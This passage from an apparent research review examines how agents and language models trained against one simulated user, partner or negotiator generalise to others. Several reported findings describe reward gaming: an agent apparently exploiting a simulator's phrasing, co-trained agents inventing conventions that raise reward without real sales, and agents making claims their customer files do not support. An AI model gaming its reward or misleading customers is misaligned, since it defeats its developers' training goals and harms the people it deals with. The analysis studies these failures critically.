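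### When agents learn to model their partners

If success does depend on the partner's habits, an agent has to recognise and respond to them. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) examines when agents learn to do this without special training. The study used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next, in a version of Overcooked. The partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The learner could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, but was rewarded only for soups delivered.

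The researchers compared learners that had trained with many partners they could direct, many partners they could not direct, or only one partner. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could read a new partner's speeds from the learner's memory. Accuracy was highest for learners that had trained with many partners they could direct, lower for those with only one partner, and lowest for those with many partners they could not direct. Learners therefore needed both a variety of partners and the ability to act on what they found out about them.

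These differences affected how well the learners worked with new partners. In one experiment, the learner could not see its partner. It had to use its own position, what it was holding and the rewards to judge how competent the partner was. After training with many partners, it delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 after training with one. A network without memory delivered 1.08. In another experiment, the partner's strengths changed halfway through an episode. Soup production recovered as the learner gave its partner the other job.

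This may help explain why the earlier experiments had different outcomes. Two partners that always train together can build each other's habits into their policies, so they gain little from learning to identify a partner. That causes no trouble in a game like gathering, but it does in Hanabi, where the meaning of a hint depends on who gives it. The explanation is tentative because Mon-Williams and colleagues used only one game, and their partners differed in speed and competence rather than in conventions, which could be much harder to work out.

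Changing the task can also make a convention less useful, even with only one partner. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which two agents must go to different goals. When the goals and starting positions never changed, self-play agents did poorly with separately trained partners, because a pair could learn a fixed rule such as red goes up and blue goes down. When the positions changed in every episode, agents trained by the same algorithm scored 0.931 with partners they had not trained with, on a layout they had never seen, close to the 0.955 of an ideal partner.

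But some conventions survive a change of layout. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same training to a game in which both agents must meet at one of two goals. The agents handled new goal positions, but their scores fell when they were paired with separately trained partners. A rule such as "meet at the upper goal" would work in almost any layout, as long as both agents follow it. In Overcooked, self-play agents trained on many kitchens still disagreed about which way to walk around the ring-shaped one.

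## Language models trained against one simulated user or negotiator

Developers who want a language model to deal well with people seldom train it with people, because each practice conversation takes someone's time. They usually prompt a second language model to play the customer, student or negotiator instead. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant kind of user simulator for training assistants. The second model stays frozen while the first one learns. It can play thousands of characters, but they all share its habits because the same model writes every reply.

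### How a prompted model differs from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these habits on τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. The agent can look things up in a database and must follow company rules. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators that dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

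The language model GPT-4o was a wordier and more polite customer than the people were:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once, whereas people gave them gradually. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators were more likely to suggest politely that the agent try something else. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for overall resemblance to the human participants, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were compared with each other.

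Such customers are easier to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its encounters with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The gap remains with more recent models. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates between 82.4% and 84.4% for a GPT-5.5 agent when three frontier models played the customer, and compares them with the same 63.6% for people. If that figure comes from the earlier study, where the agent was GPT-5.2, some of the difference is due to the better agent.

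A more detailed character description does not necessarily help. In another of Phan and colleagues' comparisons with human conversations, GPT-5.5 scored 99.3 out of 100 for keeping to its persona, which left almost no room for improvement. The models differed from people in how the conversation unfolded. Claude Opus 5, the closest to people overall among the models without special training for the role, scored 69.5 for how it exchanged information and 72.5 for pacing. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings about human customers to a simulator's prompt in a trial on 50 tasks, some habits moved closer to people's, but the overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

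A simulator can be too lenient, too predictable or both. These faults have different effects, and the bargaining game can isolate the effect of predictability. A language model chooses each word at random, using probabilities that depend on the conversation so far. The *temperature* setting, T, changes those probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. At T = 1 they are unchanged. At T = 0.1, if one word has a probability of 70% and the only alternative has 30%, the model chooses the first word 99.98% of the time.

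Suppose a simulated counterpart answers each demand with one word, "accept" or "refuse", and the probability of acceptance falls as the demand rises:

| Demand | Accepted at T = 1 | Return at T = 1 | Return at T = 0.1 | Average return in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 95% | 5.70 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 85% | 5.95 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 70% | 5.60 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 20% | 1.80 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

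At the higher temperature, T = 1, the best demand against the simulator is 7, with a return of 5.95. At the lower temperature, it is 8, with a return of 8.0. The underlying model is the same in both cases, but the more predictable simulator produces a higher training score and a worse policy, which earns 3.2 in use instead of 4.2. But the added randomness doesn't correct the simulator's leniency, and even the policy trained at T = 1 earns less in use than a demand of 5 would.

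### Training with less randomness

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison with a customer-service agent in *LOGIGEN*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, setting the customer's sampling temperature to 0.1 in one condition and 1.0 in the other. They then tested the agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer. GPT-4.1 had not been used in training.

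The agent with the low-temperature customer earned higher rewards in training and reached them sooner. Its scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high to the end. With GPT-4.1, its score on the retail tasks rose until about training step 600 or 700 and then fell sharply. The other agent had lower training rewards throughout, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the first agent's.

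The idealised learner showed the same rise and fall in the bargaining game, and there too the training scores didn't show the turning point. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to exploit the simulator's phrasing, for example by asking questions in a way that drew favourable answers. The scores are consistent with that, but they don't show which habits the agent used. Higher training rewards alone aren't evidence of exploitation, because a less random customer is also easier to learn from. The fall with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence, but it comes from a single held-out simulator.

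The same caution applies to the best-known score from this work. Zeng and colleagues' main agent, trained with the simulated customer at temperature 1.0, solved 79.5% of the τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and this test. The agent faced new tasks with a familiar counterpart, so its score is closer to J_train than to J_deploy. GPT-5 scored 80.0% in the same comparison, but with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

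In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) call the general problem *simulator collapse*. Language models are prone to *mode collapse*, repeatedly producing their most typical response even when many others would be plausible. A policy trained against such a model learns narrow strategies that suit the typical response but transfer poorly to other simulators and to people. The policy's own behaviour also becomes less varied.

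One remedy from Yu and colleagues keeps the single frozen model. In *verbalized sampling*, the simulator writes out a distribution of possible replies with their probabilities, and the next message is drawn at random from it. Raising the temperature can only flatten probabilities that may already be lopsided, whereas verbalized sampling uses the alternatives the model can describe when prompted. In tests on persuasion, customer service and collaborative tasks, success with held-out counterparts was up to 9% higher than after ordinary training with one simulator. Since the model was the same, some of the usual drop in success with new counterparts must come from how developers sample its replies, not from having only one model.

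### Simulators fitted to human text

Suh and colleagues studied how the choice of user simulator affects the assistant that people eventually use. They trained separate copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against four simulators built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-playing simulators. The first had only a description of the user's aim, the second took its opening message from a real conversation, and the third received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. They fine-tuned the fourth to write the user's side of WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The reward was the average of the scores that two other language models gave each finished conversation.

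They then tested the assistants with every simulator. A fifth one, which they fitted to later WildChat conversations, appeared only in the tests. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with persona role-play | Trained with human-text simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
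| Persona role-play | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Human-text simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second human-text simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Some simulated users are harder to please than others, so the gain over the original assistant is a better measure than the raw score. Training with the plain role-play simulator added 20.0 points when the assistant was tested with that same simulator, but only about 12 when it was tested with the two human-text simulators. Training with a human-text simulator added at least 20 points with all five simulators.

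The assistant trained with the human-text simulator did at least as well with each role-playing simulator as the assistant trained with that simulator. There was therefore no tradeoff, unlike in the bargaining game. In this respect the task resembles the attacker-defender game, where one policy beats every attacker.

Role-play training did worse in the test with people. Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants. At each of five or more turns, participants saw both replies side by side, chose one, and continued from there. The assistant trained with plain role-play was chosen over the original assistant 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the human-text simulator was chosen over the original 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%) and over the one trained with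 role-play 57.3% of the time (53.4% to 61.1%).

The 12-point gain with unfamiliar simulators thus became no detectable gain with people. One possible reason is that the conversations in the table used different simulated users but were scored by the same models that had supplied the training reward. These judges were in effect a second frozen counterpart, and an assistant could carry over whatever it had learned about what they scored highly. When three different language models judged real conversations from the WildBench benchmark, the plain role-play assistant beat the original in 55.4% of cases, and the assistant trained with the human-text simulator did so in 68.4%. However, the human study also used different writing tasks, so the judges may not explain the whole discrepancy.

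Automatic rewards that involve no judging model can also differ from people's opinions. τ-bench compares the final state of the database with the expected one. When it marked an encounter as a failure, Zhou and colleagues' participants considered the encounter successful 70.6% of the time. They considered a third of the encounters it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful.

Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulator, and their intervals do not account for variation between training runs, but they repeated the WildBench comparison with simulators of other sizes. Three assistants trained with persona role-play had win rates of 60.0% to 63.3% against the original, whether the simulator had 14 or 32 billion parameters. Three trained with human-text simulators had win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, the highest with the largest simulator. The two groups do not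 overlap, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. A larger model role-plays more fluently but not necessarily more like a human user, while a larger model fitted to human messages predicts them better.

In creative writing, the assistant trained with the human-text simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the benchmark's requirements than the one trained with plain role-play. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding, where a correct answer depends less on the user. The gap between assistants widened over a conversation when the human-text simulator played the user, but stayed constant when a role-playing simulator did.

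The human-text simulator was a single frozen model, but one model can act as many different counterparts. In the bargaining game, for example, a single program with a fixed rule could draw a new threshold between 5 and 9 at the start of every encounter. Reinforcement learning against that program settles on a demand of 5, the best demand for the population. A model fitted to many people's messages can do the same if it reproduces the differences between those people. A role-playing model with a fixed manner is closer to the original training counterpart, whatever names and personas it is given.

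Fitting a simulator to human text does not guarantee that it will behave like a person. UserLM, which other researchers built from the same WildChat data, scored only 62.0 for resemblance to people in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, well below the best prompted model. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor scores of such specialised models to difficulty following complicated role instructions. WildChat also contains few examples of customer-service requests, such as returning a pair of shoes, because it records people chatting with an assistant about their own concerns.

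Phan and colleagues tried to combine human data with better control of the role. They trained a nine-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, including some in which users reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for showing 13 awkward but realistic behaviours at suitable moments, such as gradually changing its requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question. The simulator scored 94.0 on the fidelity measure on which Claude Opus 5 scored a total of 80.6.

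They froze the simulator and trained one agent with it and a second, in the same way, with GPT-5.5 as the user. In tests with nine other simulators across eight environments, the agent trained with the purpose-built simulator averaged 29.54, and the agent trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10. The first agent scored higher with every simulator, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. Using the purpose-built simulator's private reasoning to coach its agent during training raised that agent's average to 31.09.

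All nine wins come from comparing the same two agents, so they are good evidence that one agent is better than the other, but weaker evidence that the training method would produce a better agent next time. Also, two of the nine simulators are Claude models, and none of the nine is a person. The lack of human testing is a reason for caution, because in Suh and colleagues' results, role-play training looked useful in every test except when people were the judges.

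### Negotiators that learned from one opponent

Negotiation is more demanding for a policy than assistance, because the counterpart has different goals. Using Lewis and colleagues' game of books, hats and balls, Wang and colleagues trained nine-billion-parameter policies in three ways: against the frozen model Qwen-3.5-9B, against the frozen and much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro, or in pairs where both sides learned. Each cell below gives the agreement rate, then the average return in points out of 10. The returns are the published agreement rates multiplied by the share of the total value that the policy secured when it reached a deal.

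| Policy | With training counterpart | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against Qwen | 89.7%, 6.8 | 79.4%, 2.9 | 59.6%, 1.9 | 56.3%, 3.4 |
| Trained against DeepSeek | 86.4%, 5.3 | 88.4%, 5.2 | 86.4%, 5.3 | 46.2%, 3.0 |
| Co-trained, first agent | 97.4%, 5.5 | 94.8%, 5.6 | 98.4%, 5.7 | 71.9%, 5.0 |
| Co-trained, second agent | 97.4%, 7.9 | 92.9%, 6.3 | 92.7%, 5.7 | 70.6%, 4.9 |

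The policy trained against Qwen has the clearest generalisation gap. Its agreement rate fell by 30 percentage points when it negotiated with DeepSeek instead. That drop understates the loss, because the policy also got a smaller share of the total value in the deals it made, about a third compared with about three quarters against Qwen. Its average return fell from 6.8 points to 1.9. Against GLM-5.2, it still reached agreement almost 80% of the time but lost more than half of its return.

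Training against DeepSeek alone prepared the larger policy for at least one other opponent, GLM-5.2, a model of similar ability given the same instructions. Similarity between the two opponents doesn't fully explain this, because a smaller policy with four billion parameters was also trained against DeepSeek, and its agreement rate fell from 56.7% to 40.6% with GLM-5.2. The larger policy may have learned more of what the two opponents had in common.

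Wang and colleagues rely heavily on the last column, taking the drop to 46.2% and 56.3% between identical copies as a direct measurement of how far the policies had specialised. The drop could also occur because both copies bargain hard. Suppose both sides name a demand, and the deal goes through if the two add up to no more than 10. The best response to a counterpart that always asks for 2 is to ask for 8. Two copies of that policy ask for a total of 16 and never agree. The same policy would still earn 8 with every counterpart that asks for 2, so it could fail completely with itself and still have no gap with a population of such counterparts.

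The co-trained agents also did worse with copies of themselves, agreeing with each other 97.4% of the time but with their own copies only 71.9% and 70.6% of the time. If a low score between copies proved overfitting, these agents would be overfitted too, yet they did well with both outside models. Even without training for the game, DeepSeek reached agreement with itself in only 75.3% of encounters, compared with 84.4% with GLM-5.2. Transcripts of the failed encounters would help to decide between the explanations by showing whether the copies refused to give way, misunderstood each other or sent messages in an invalid format, which also counted as no deal.

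Testing an agent against a copy of itself is still realistic for some uses. If a company sells the same negotiating agent to buyers and suppliers, copies will negotiate with each other, so the population should include them. For an agent that will deal only with people, the columns for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek are more relevant, although both are language models rather than people.

The co-trained agents' higher agreement rates with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek are statistically significant (p < 0.01). The tests were run on a sample of 1,000 negotiation scenarios, so they support predictions about new scenarios with these two models, not about new counterparts. If each model were equally likely to favour either method, co-training would produce the higher rate with both a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a broader set of counterparts would strengthen their claim.

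### A pool of three, and a counterpart that learns

Adding a few more models to the training seems an obvious remedy, and Wang and colleagues tried it in a second task, selling cars by telephone. The agent calls a customer who has shown some interest and asks to stay in touch on WeChat, a messaging service. In the test, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers with different profiles, and each agent called every customer three times. The published figures give the share of customers who agreed in at least one, two or all three of the calls. Adding those three shares and dividing by three gives the success rate over all calls, which is the second column here:

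| Customer in training | Success in at least one of three calls | Success rate over all calls |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of recorded calls only) | 62.8% | 29.9% |
| Frozen model fitted to recorded calls | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| Pool of three frozen models | 64.2% | 31.5% |
| Customer that learns with the agent | 89.6% | 58.9% |

For each practice scenario, the agent faced a model picked at random from a pool of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.5-122B. Training against this pool produced a much worse agent than training against DeepSeek alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the agent learned from the other two models interfered with the strategy it was learning against DeepSeek. The agent's average training return was 0.41 with DeepSeek, 0.34 with GLM-5.2 and 0.33 with Qwen. Wang and colleagues conclude that a variety of counterparts is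 no substitute for one that changes gradually.

The result does not fully support that conclusion. The pool-trained agent was barely better than the imitating agent it started from, 31.5% against 29.9% over all calls. It may never have mastered its three training customers, in which case its failure with a fourth would not be a case of poor generalisation. If the total amount of practice was the same as in the other runs, it had only a third as much with each model. Longer training or different settings might have changed the outcome. Testing the finished agent with those three customers would show whether it had mastered them. The training returns can't show this, because they are averages over the whole run, including the early stages.

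The three models may also have added less variety than one might expect, since all were prompted language models and such models share cooperative habits. Whatever the cause, the result shows that three counterparts are not necessarily better than one.

Of the two agents trained with a single frozen customer, the one that practiced with a customer fitted to recorded calls was weaker than the one that practiced with DeepSeek. This complicates the case for human data and seems to contradict Suh and colleagues. But the test customer was also a prompted language model, so practice with DeepSeek may have been good preparation for it. The order was reversed among the smaller agents, which won over 37.2% of customers at least once after practice with the fitted customer and 22.4% after practice with DeepSeek.

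The comparison with the customer fitted to recorded calls is the fairest test of co-training, because the learning customer started from the same model. Letting the customer learn raised the success rate over all calls from 42.9% to 58.9%. Two human annotators checked 200 calls from the various agents, and each agreed with the recorded outcome 92% of the time. This confirms that the simulated customers consented, but not that human customers would have.

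Co-training needed several safeguards to work. In 30% of the practice calls, one side faced an earlier version of the other. The customer also learned more slowly than the agent, and a judging model rewarded it separately for realistic behaviour and sensible decisions. When Wang and colleagues removed the earlier versions and had both sides learn at the same pace, the agent's reward collapsed after about 25 rounds of training and its messages became repetitive templates. When both sides shared one reward, they developed conventions that raised the reward without producing real sales. The agent trained with a shared reward won over 38.0% of customers at least once, far fewer than the imitating agent, so a counterpart that learns can be much worse than a frozen one.

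Higher success can also come with lower accuracy. The test separately checked for claims that the customer's file did not support. Larger agents did no worse on this check after co-training than after practice with a frozen customer. Smaller agents made such claims at a rate of 28.6% after co-training, compared with 9.7% after practice with the frozen customer fitted to recorded calls.

During co-training, the agent's success rate with a fixed customer first rose and then fell. Wang and colleagues read the fall as a sign that the agent was adapting to a changing customer instead of memorising a fixed one. In *Territory Paint Wars*, a similar fall meant that the two learners had specialised against each other. The curve is consistent with both explanations, and the only evidence favouring Wang and colleagues' reading is the final test with GPT-5.5, a single model.

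Yu and colleagues combined variety with co-training by training a policy together with a population of simulators that also learn. Success with held-out counterparts was up to 14% higher than after training with one frozen simulator, compared with up to 9% for verbalized sampling, and a study with people found similar gains. In the telephone task, the pool was varied but frozen, while the co-trained customer changed but was joined only by its own past versions. A population that learns differs from both, so its success does not contradict the frozen pool's failure, but it makes it less likely that variety caused that failure.

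## What can be done with only one counterpart

A developer who can get only one counterpart can still do better than training a best response to it. But data from that counterpart contain no information about how others differ from it, so any better method has to assume something about those differences.

### Trusting the model only in part

Johanson and colleagues showed that best responses did badly against other poker programs, and they proposed a compromise. Suppose a player has a model of a program and will face a new version of it, which will probably play 75% of hands as before. The player can solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a *restricted Nash response*. It is the best response to the model when p = 1, and when p = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy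 for the original game and does not depend on the model.

To use the idea in the bargaining game, the developer also has to say what a counterpart that doesn't fit the model might do. Suppose again that a rule guarantees that no threshold is below 5, so a demand of 5 is safe with everyone. A demand of 8 earns 8 if the new counterpart behaves like the training counterpart, which has probability p, and nothing if its threshold is 5. Demanding 8 is therefore better only if

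8p > 5, or p > 5/8

Demands of 6 and 7 are never best, because they fail with the same worst-case counterpart as a demand of 8 and earn less when they succeed. Only two in five counterparts in the population accept 8, so the safe demand is best. A developer who has met only the training counterpart doesn't know that figure and has to choose p by judgement.

This calculation assumes the unknown counterpart is hostile. In poker, a self-interested counterpart plays the same way as a hostile one, because one side's gain is the other's loss. In bargaining, a counterpart that cared only about its own units would accept a demand of 9, so assuming self-interest would give no protection against rejection. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) generalises the restricted Nash response to games that are not zero-sum.

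The bargaining game offers only a choice between 5 and 8, but poker has many strategies in between. Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response wins as much from the model as any strategy that is no easier to exploit. In their experiments, giving up a little of the winnings from the model greatly reduced the worst-case loss. They chose p for each of their seven programs so that the worst-case loss was about 0.1 small bets per hand. The best responses had lost most of their pairings with programs they did not target. The restricted responses lost only five of 42, some by less than the margin of error, and broke even in one. Their winnings from the programs they did target, in small bets per hand, depended on how weak the program was:

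| Program | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2.17 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| A80 | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| PsOpti6 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| S1399 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

A single value of p treats the model as equally reliable everywhere. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, showed what can go wrong. Their model assumed that the opponent would call (match the bet) in any situation missing from the data. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the resulting strategy easier to exploit and also less profitable against the real opponent. Their *data-biased response* sets a separate confidence for each situation, for example

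P_conf = P_max × n / (s + n)

where n is the number of times the opponent has acted in that situation, s is a constant and P_max is the highest confidence allowed. With s = 1, one observation gives half of P_max and nine give 90%. Where there are no observations, the confidence is zero and the method assumes the worst, as pessimism does. With a similar rule, a few hundred hands brought only a small gain but did little harm.

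This confidence applies only to the opponent that supplied the data. After a thousand accepted demands of 8, n/(1 + n) is 0.999, far above 5/8, but a new counterpart still accepts 8 only 40% of the time. If the policy will meet other counterparts, P_max has to reflect the uncertainty about whether they resemble the first. P_max therefore can't be determined from encounters with the first counterpart, however many there are.

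### Preparing for a less helpful partner

Instead of specifying the worst counterpart, a developer can let an adversary alter the partner's behaviour and make large alterations expensive. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, do this for cooperative tasks. If the partner's strategy is q, a strategy x has the value

min over p of [ U(x, p) + KL(p ‖ q) / τ ]

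Here U is the ordinary expected return, p is the strategy that the adversary substitutes for q, and τ is the degree of risk aversion. When τ is close to zero, the adversary can hardly change q, so the value is close to the ordinary return. As τ grows, the value approaches the worst case. In practice, each agent trains with an adversary that learns to lower the agent's return while staying close to the current partner's policy.

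The KL term is infinite if the adversary uses a reply that the training counterpart never gives. In the bargaining game, the training counterpart never refuses 8, so the adversary can't either, and a risk-averse learner demands 8 whatever the value of τ. Now suppose the counterpart refused 8 one time in ten but always accepted 7. A demand of 8 would be worth 7.2 to an ordinary learner but only 6.8 to a risk-averse learner at τ = 0.1, so the risk-averse learner would demand 7. More risk aversion would not lower the demand further. Once deployed, a learner that demands 7 would do better than one that demands 8, but worse than one that demands 5. The method therefore guards against counterparts that often do what the training counterpart does occasionally, but not against entirely new replies.

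Risk aversion also discourages *free-riding* among cooperating agents, in which one agent leaves the work to the other. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, both players gain 1 if at least one of them works, and each player who works loses 0.4. A player whose partner always works does best by doing nothing, but two players who both do nothing earn nothing. A risk-averse player does some of the work itself in case its partner stops. Qu and colleagues proved that, in symmetric two-player games of this kind, enough risk aversion rules out any equilibrium in which free-riding exceeds a chosen level.

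The same effect appeared in a kitchen game where every move lowers an agent's score. In all 30 runs of ordinary training, one agent left the work to the other. The risk-averse agents shared the work and scored higher, and their scores barely fell when they played with partners from other runs. In a game of tag, risk aversion also raised scores with unfamiliar partners, but it slightly lowered them in training.

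The method also works with language models. Qu and colleagues trained pairs of small Qwen models to solve school mathematics problems by debate, then paired models of different sizes. Risk-averse training raised the share of problems that both models answered correctly by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points over ordinary training. When the partner was a Llama model that had not trained for the task, it raised the Qwen models' own accuracy by 1.7 to 8.5 points. Risk-averse training did better in all ten comparisons, but these reuse the same few models, so they are weaker evidence of what a new training run would produce.

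### Changing the setting instead of the partner

Jha and colleagues kept a single partner and varied the task. Besides the small two-goal game described earlier, they built a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different solvable Overcooked kitchens. They trained one policy in these kitchens by having it play with copies of itself for three billion steps, and held out the five standard kitchens for testing.

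A convention such as "wait at the top pot" is useless in a kitchen with no top pot, whereas staying out of the other cook's way helps in every kitchen. The assumption is that strangers share the habits that survive a change of setting. In the standard kitchens, agents trained across many kitchens scored higher with partners from other runs than agents trained in those same kitchens did, including some that had practised with a population of partners. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the single-kitchen agents in that comparison scored zero.

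The results with people were more mixed. Eighty people played in two of the hardest kitchens, 40 in each. The cross-environment agents scored higher with them than agents trained by self-play or with a population, but lower than agents trained with E3T. The E3T agents had practised in the same kitchen with a partly random partner and learned to predict its actions. But people rated the cross-environment agents more highly and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to people can lose points when they play poorly.

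Varying the setting does not help when a frozen counterpart has the same habit in every setting. If the training counterpart always settles for a fifth of the total, varying the stake from 10 units to 100 will only teach the policy to demand 80% of any stake. Some conventions between learning partners also persist when the setting changes, as "meet at the upper goal" did.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get variety without altering the kitchen. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward when agents enter or come close to a chosen situation, such as a particular position in the kitchen. Copies of the learner that receive the "blocked" situation as input then find another way to do the task. The policy intended for use practises half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself. It earns the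 ordinary reward and does not receive the blocked situation as input. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would only produce incompetent partners, so the method chooses such situations less often as training continues.

In the bargaining game, penalising a split of 8 and 2 would force a self-play pair that had settled on it to find another. Penalising different splits would give the learner counterparts with different conventions. But the developer must be able to retrain the counterpart, so this doesn't work with a log or a frozen model. It also assumes that strangers differ in ways that such penalties can reproduce.

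For cooperative tasks, the gains were large. In one game, four agents must each reach a different goal. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with partners from other runs. After state blocking, the scores were 982 and 957. In two Overcooked kitchens, the average scores with partners from other runs were:

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
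| Self-play | 32 | 41 |
| Population of partners (FCP) | 107 | 166 |
| Cross-environment | 52 | 175 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 |

The last two rows are hard to compare because the state-blocking agents trained in the test kitchens, with settings tuned for each, while the cross-environment agents had never seen those kitchens but had trained for 100 times as many steps. There is clearer evidence that the blocked partners helped, since removing them cut the Counter Circuit score from 168 to 38. In a study with 40 people, state-blocking agents also had the highest scores in all five standard kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth cooperation.

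### Staying close to a broad prior

A developer may already have a policy that reflects the experience of many people, such as a model that imitates human negotiators. Reinforcement learning against one counterpart can start from this reference policy, π_ref, and pay a penalty for moving away from it. The aim is then to maximise

E[R] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. In a game with one decision, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(R(a)/λ). If the reference policy chooses every demand equally often, this is the idealised learner from the bargaining game with β = 1/λ, so the penalty has the same effect as stopping training early.

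A better reference policy changes the result. Suppose it demands 5 in 70% of encounters, 6 in 15%, 7 in 10% and 8 in 5%:

| Penalty weight λ | Average return in training | Average return in use |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 8.0 | 3.2 |

Here any reward training makes the policy worse in use, because the reference policy already suits the population. With the uniform reference policy, some reward training helped. Training returns rise in both cases, so they can't show how strong the penalty should be. The method protects against overfitting only to the extent that the reference policy comes from interactions with the right population.

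The best-known example is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and then move at the same time. A program that has learned only from copies of itself may therefore play in ways that people don't. Meta's program Cicero (2022) used a method called piKL, which searches for strong moves but penalises departures from a model that imitates human players.

For a language model, the reference policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning. That model has already been trained on text in which an enormous number of people bargain, complain and ask for help. This suggests a more hopeful view of training with one counterpart, in which the training only needs to bring out skills the model already has.

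In mathematics, training on very little data can sometimes improve performance on a wide range of problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small Qwen model repeatedly on a single problem. Its accuracy on a test of 500 varied problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on a set of 1,209 problems. Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept improving long after that. By contrast, when the customer-service agent trained with a low-temperature simulator was tested with another simulator, its scores fell late in training.

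The model already had much of the skill before training. In one of the most effective problems, the task is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the untrained model usually got every step right except the final cube root. Training with only a term that encourages varied output, and no reward for correct answers, raised test accuracy to 63.4%. Part of the improvement came from teaching the model to present its answers in the expected format. Accuracy was 71.4% without the KL penalty and 70.8% with it, so the penalty was not what prevented overfitting, although its weight was very small.

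Later papers differ on how far such gains spread. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), one-example training worked only where the model was already strong, and training on one type of puzzle did not help with other types.

The larger difficulty is that these experiments concern mathematics problems, not counterparts. A correct answer is correct whoever asks, so rewards on different problems all reinforce answering correctly, but a demand of 8 is right with one counterpart and wrong with another. The closest parallel in the mathematics experiments is rewarding a wrong answer, which did more harm than giving no reward when the model could learn that answer. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the answer "4" to the sail problem, whose true answer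 is about 12.7, the model learned to give it, and test accuracy reached only 57.0%. Accuracy reached 64.4% when they set the rewarded answer to a wrong one that the model never guessed, so it never earned a reward.

Experiments with counterparts are also evidence against the hopeful view. The negotiator trained against Qwen began as a pretrained language model, yet it earned far less with DeepSeek than with Qwen. It may have learned from its pretraining text how other negotiators behave, but training against Qwen did not reward it for using that knowledge.

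### Adapting during the encounter

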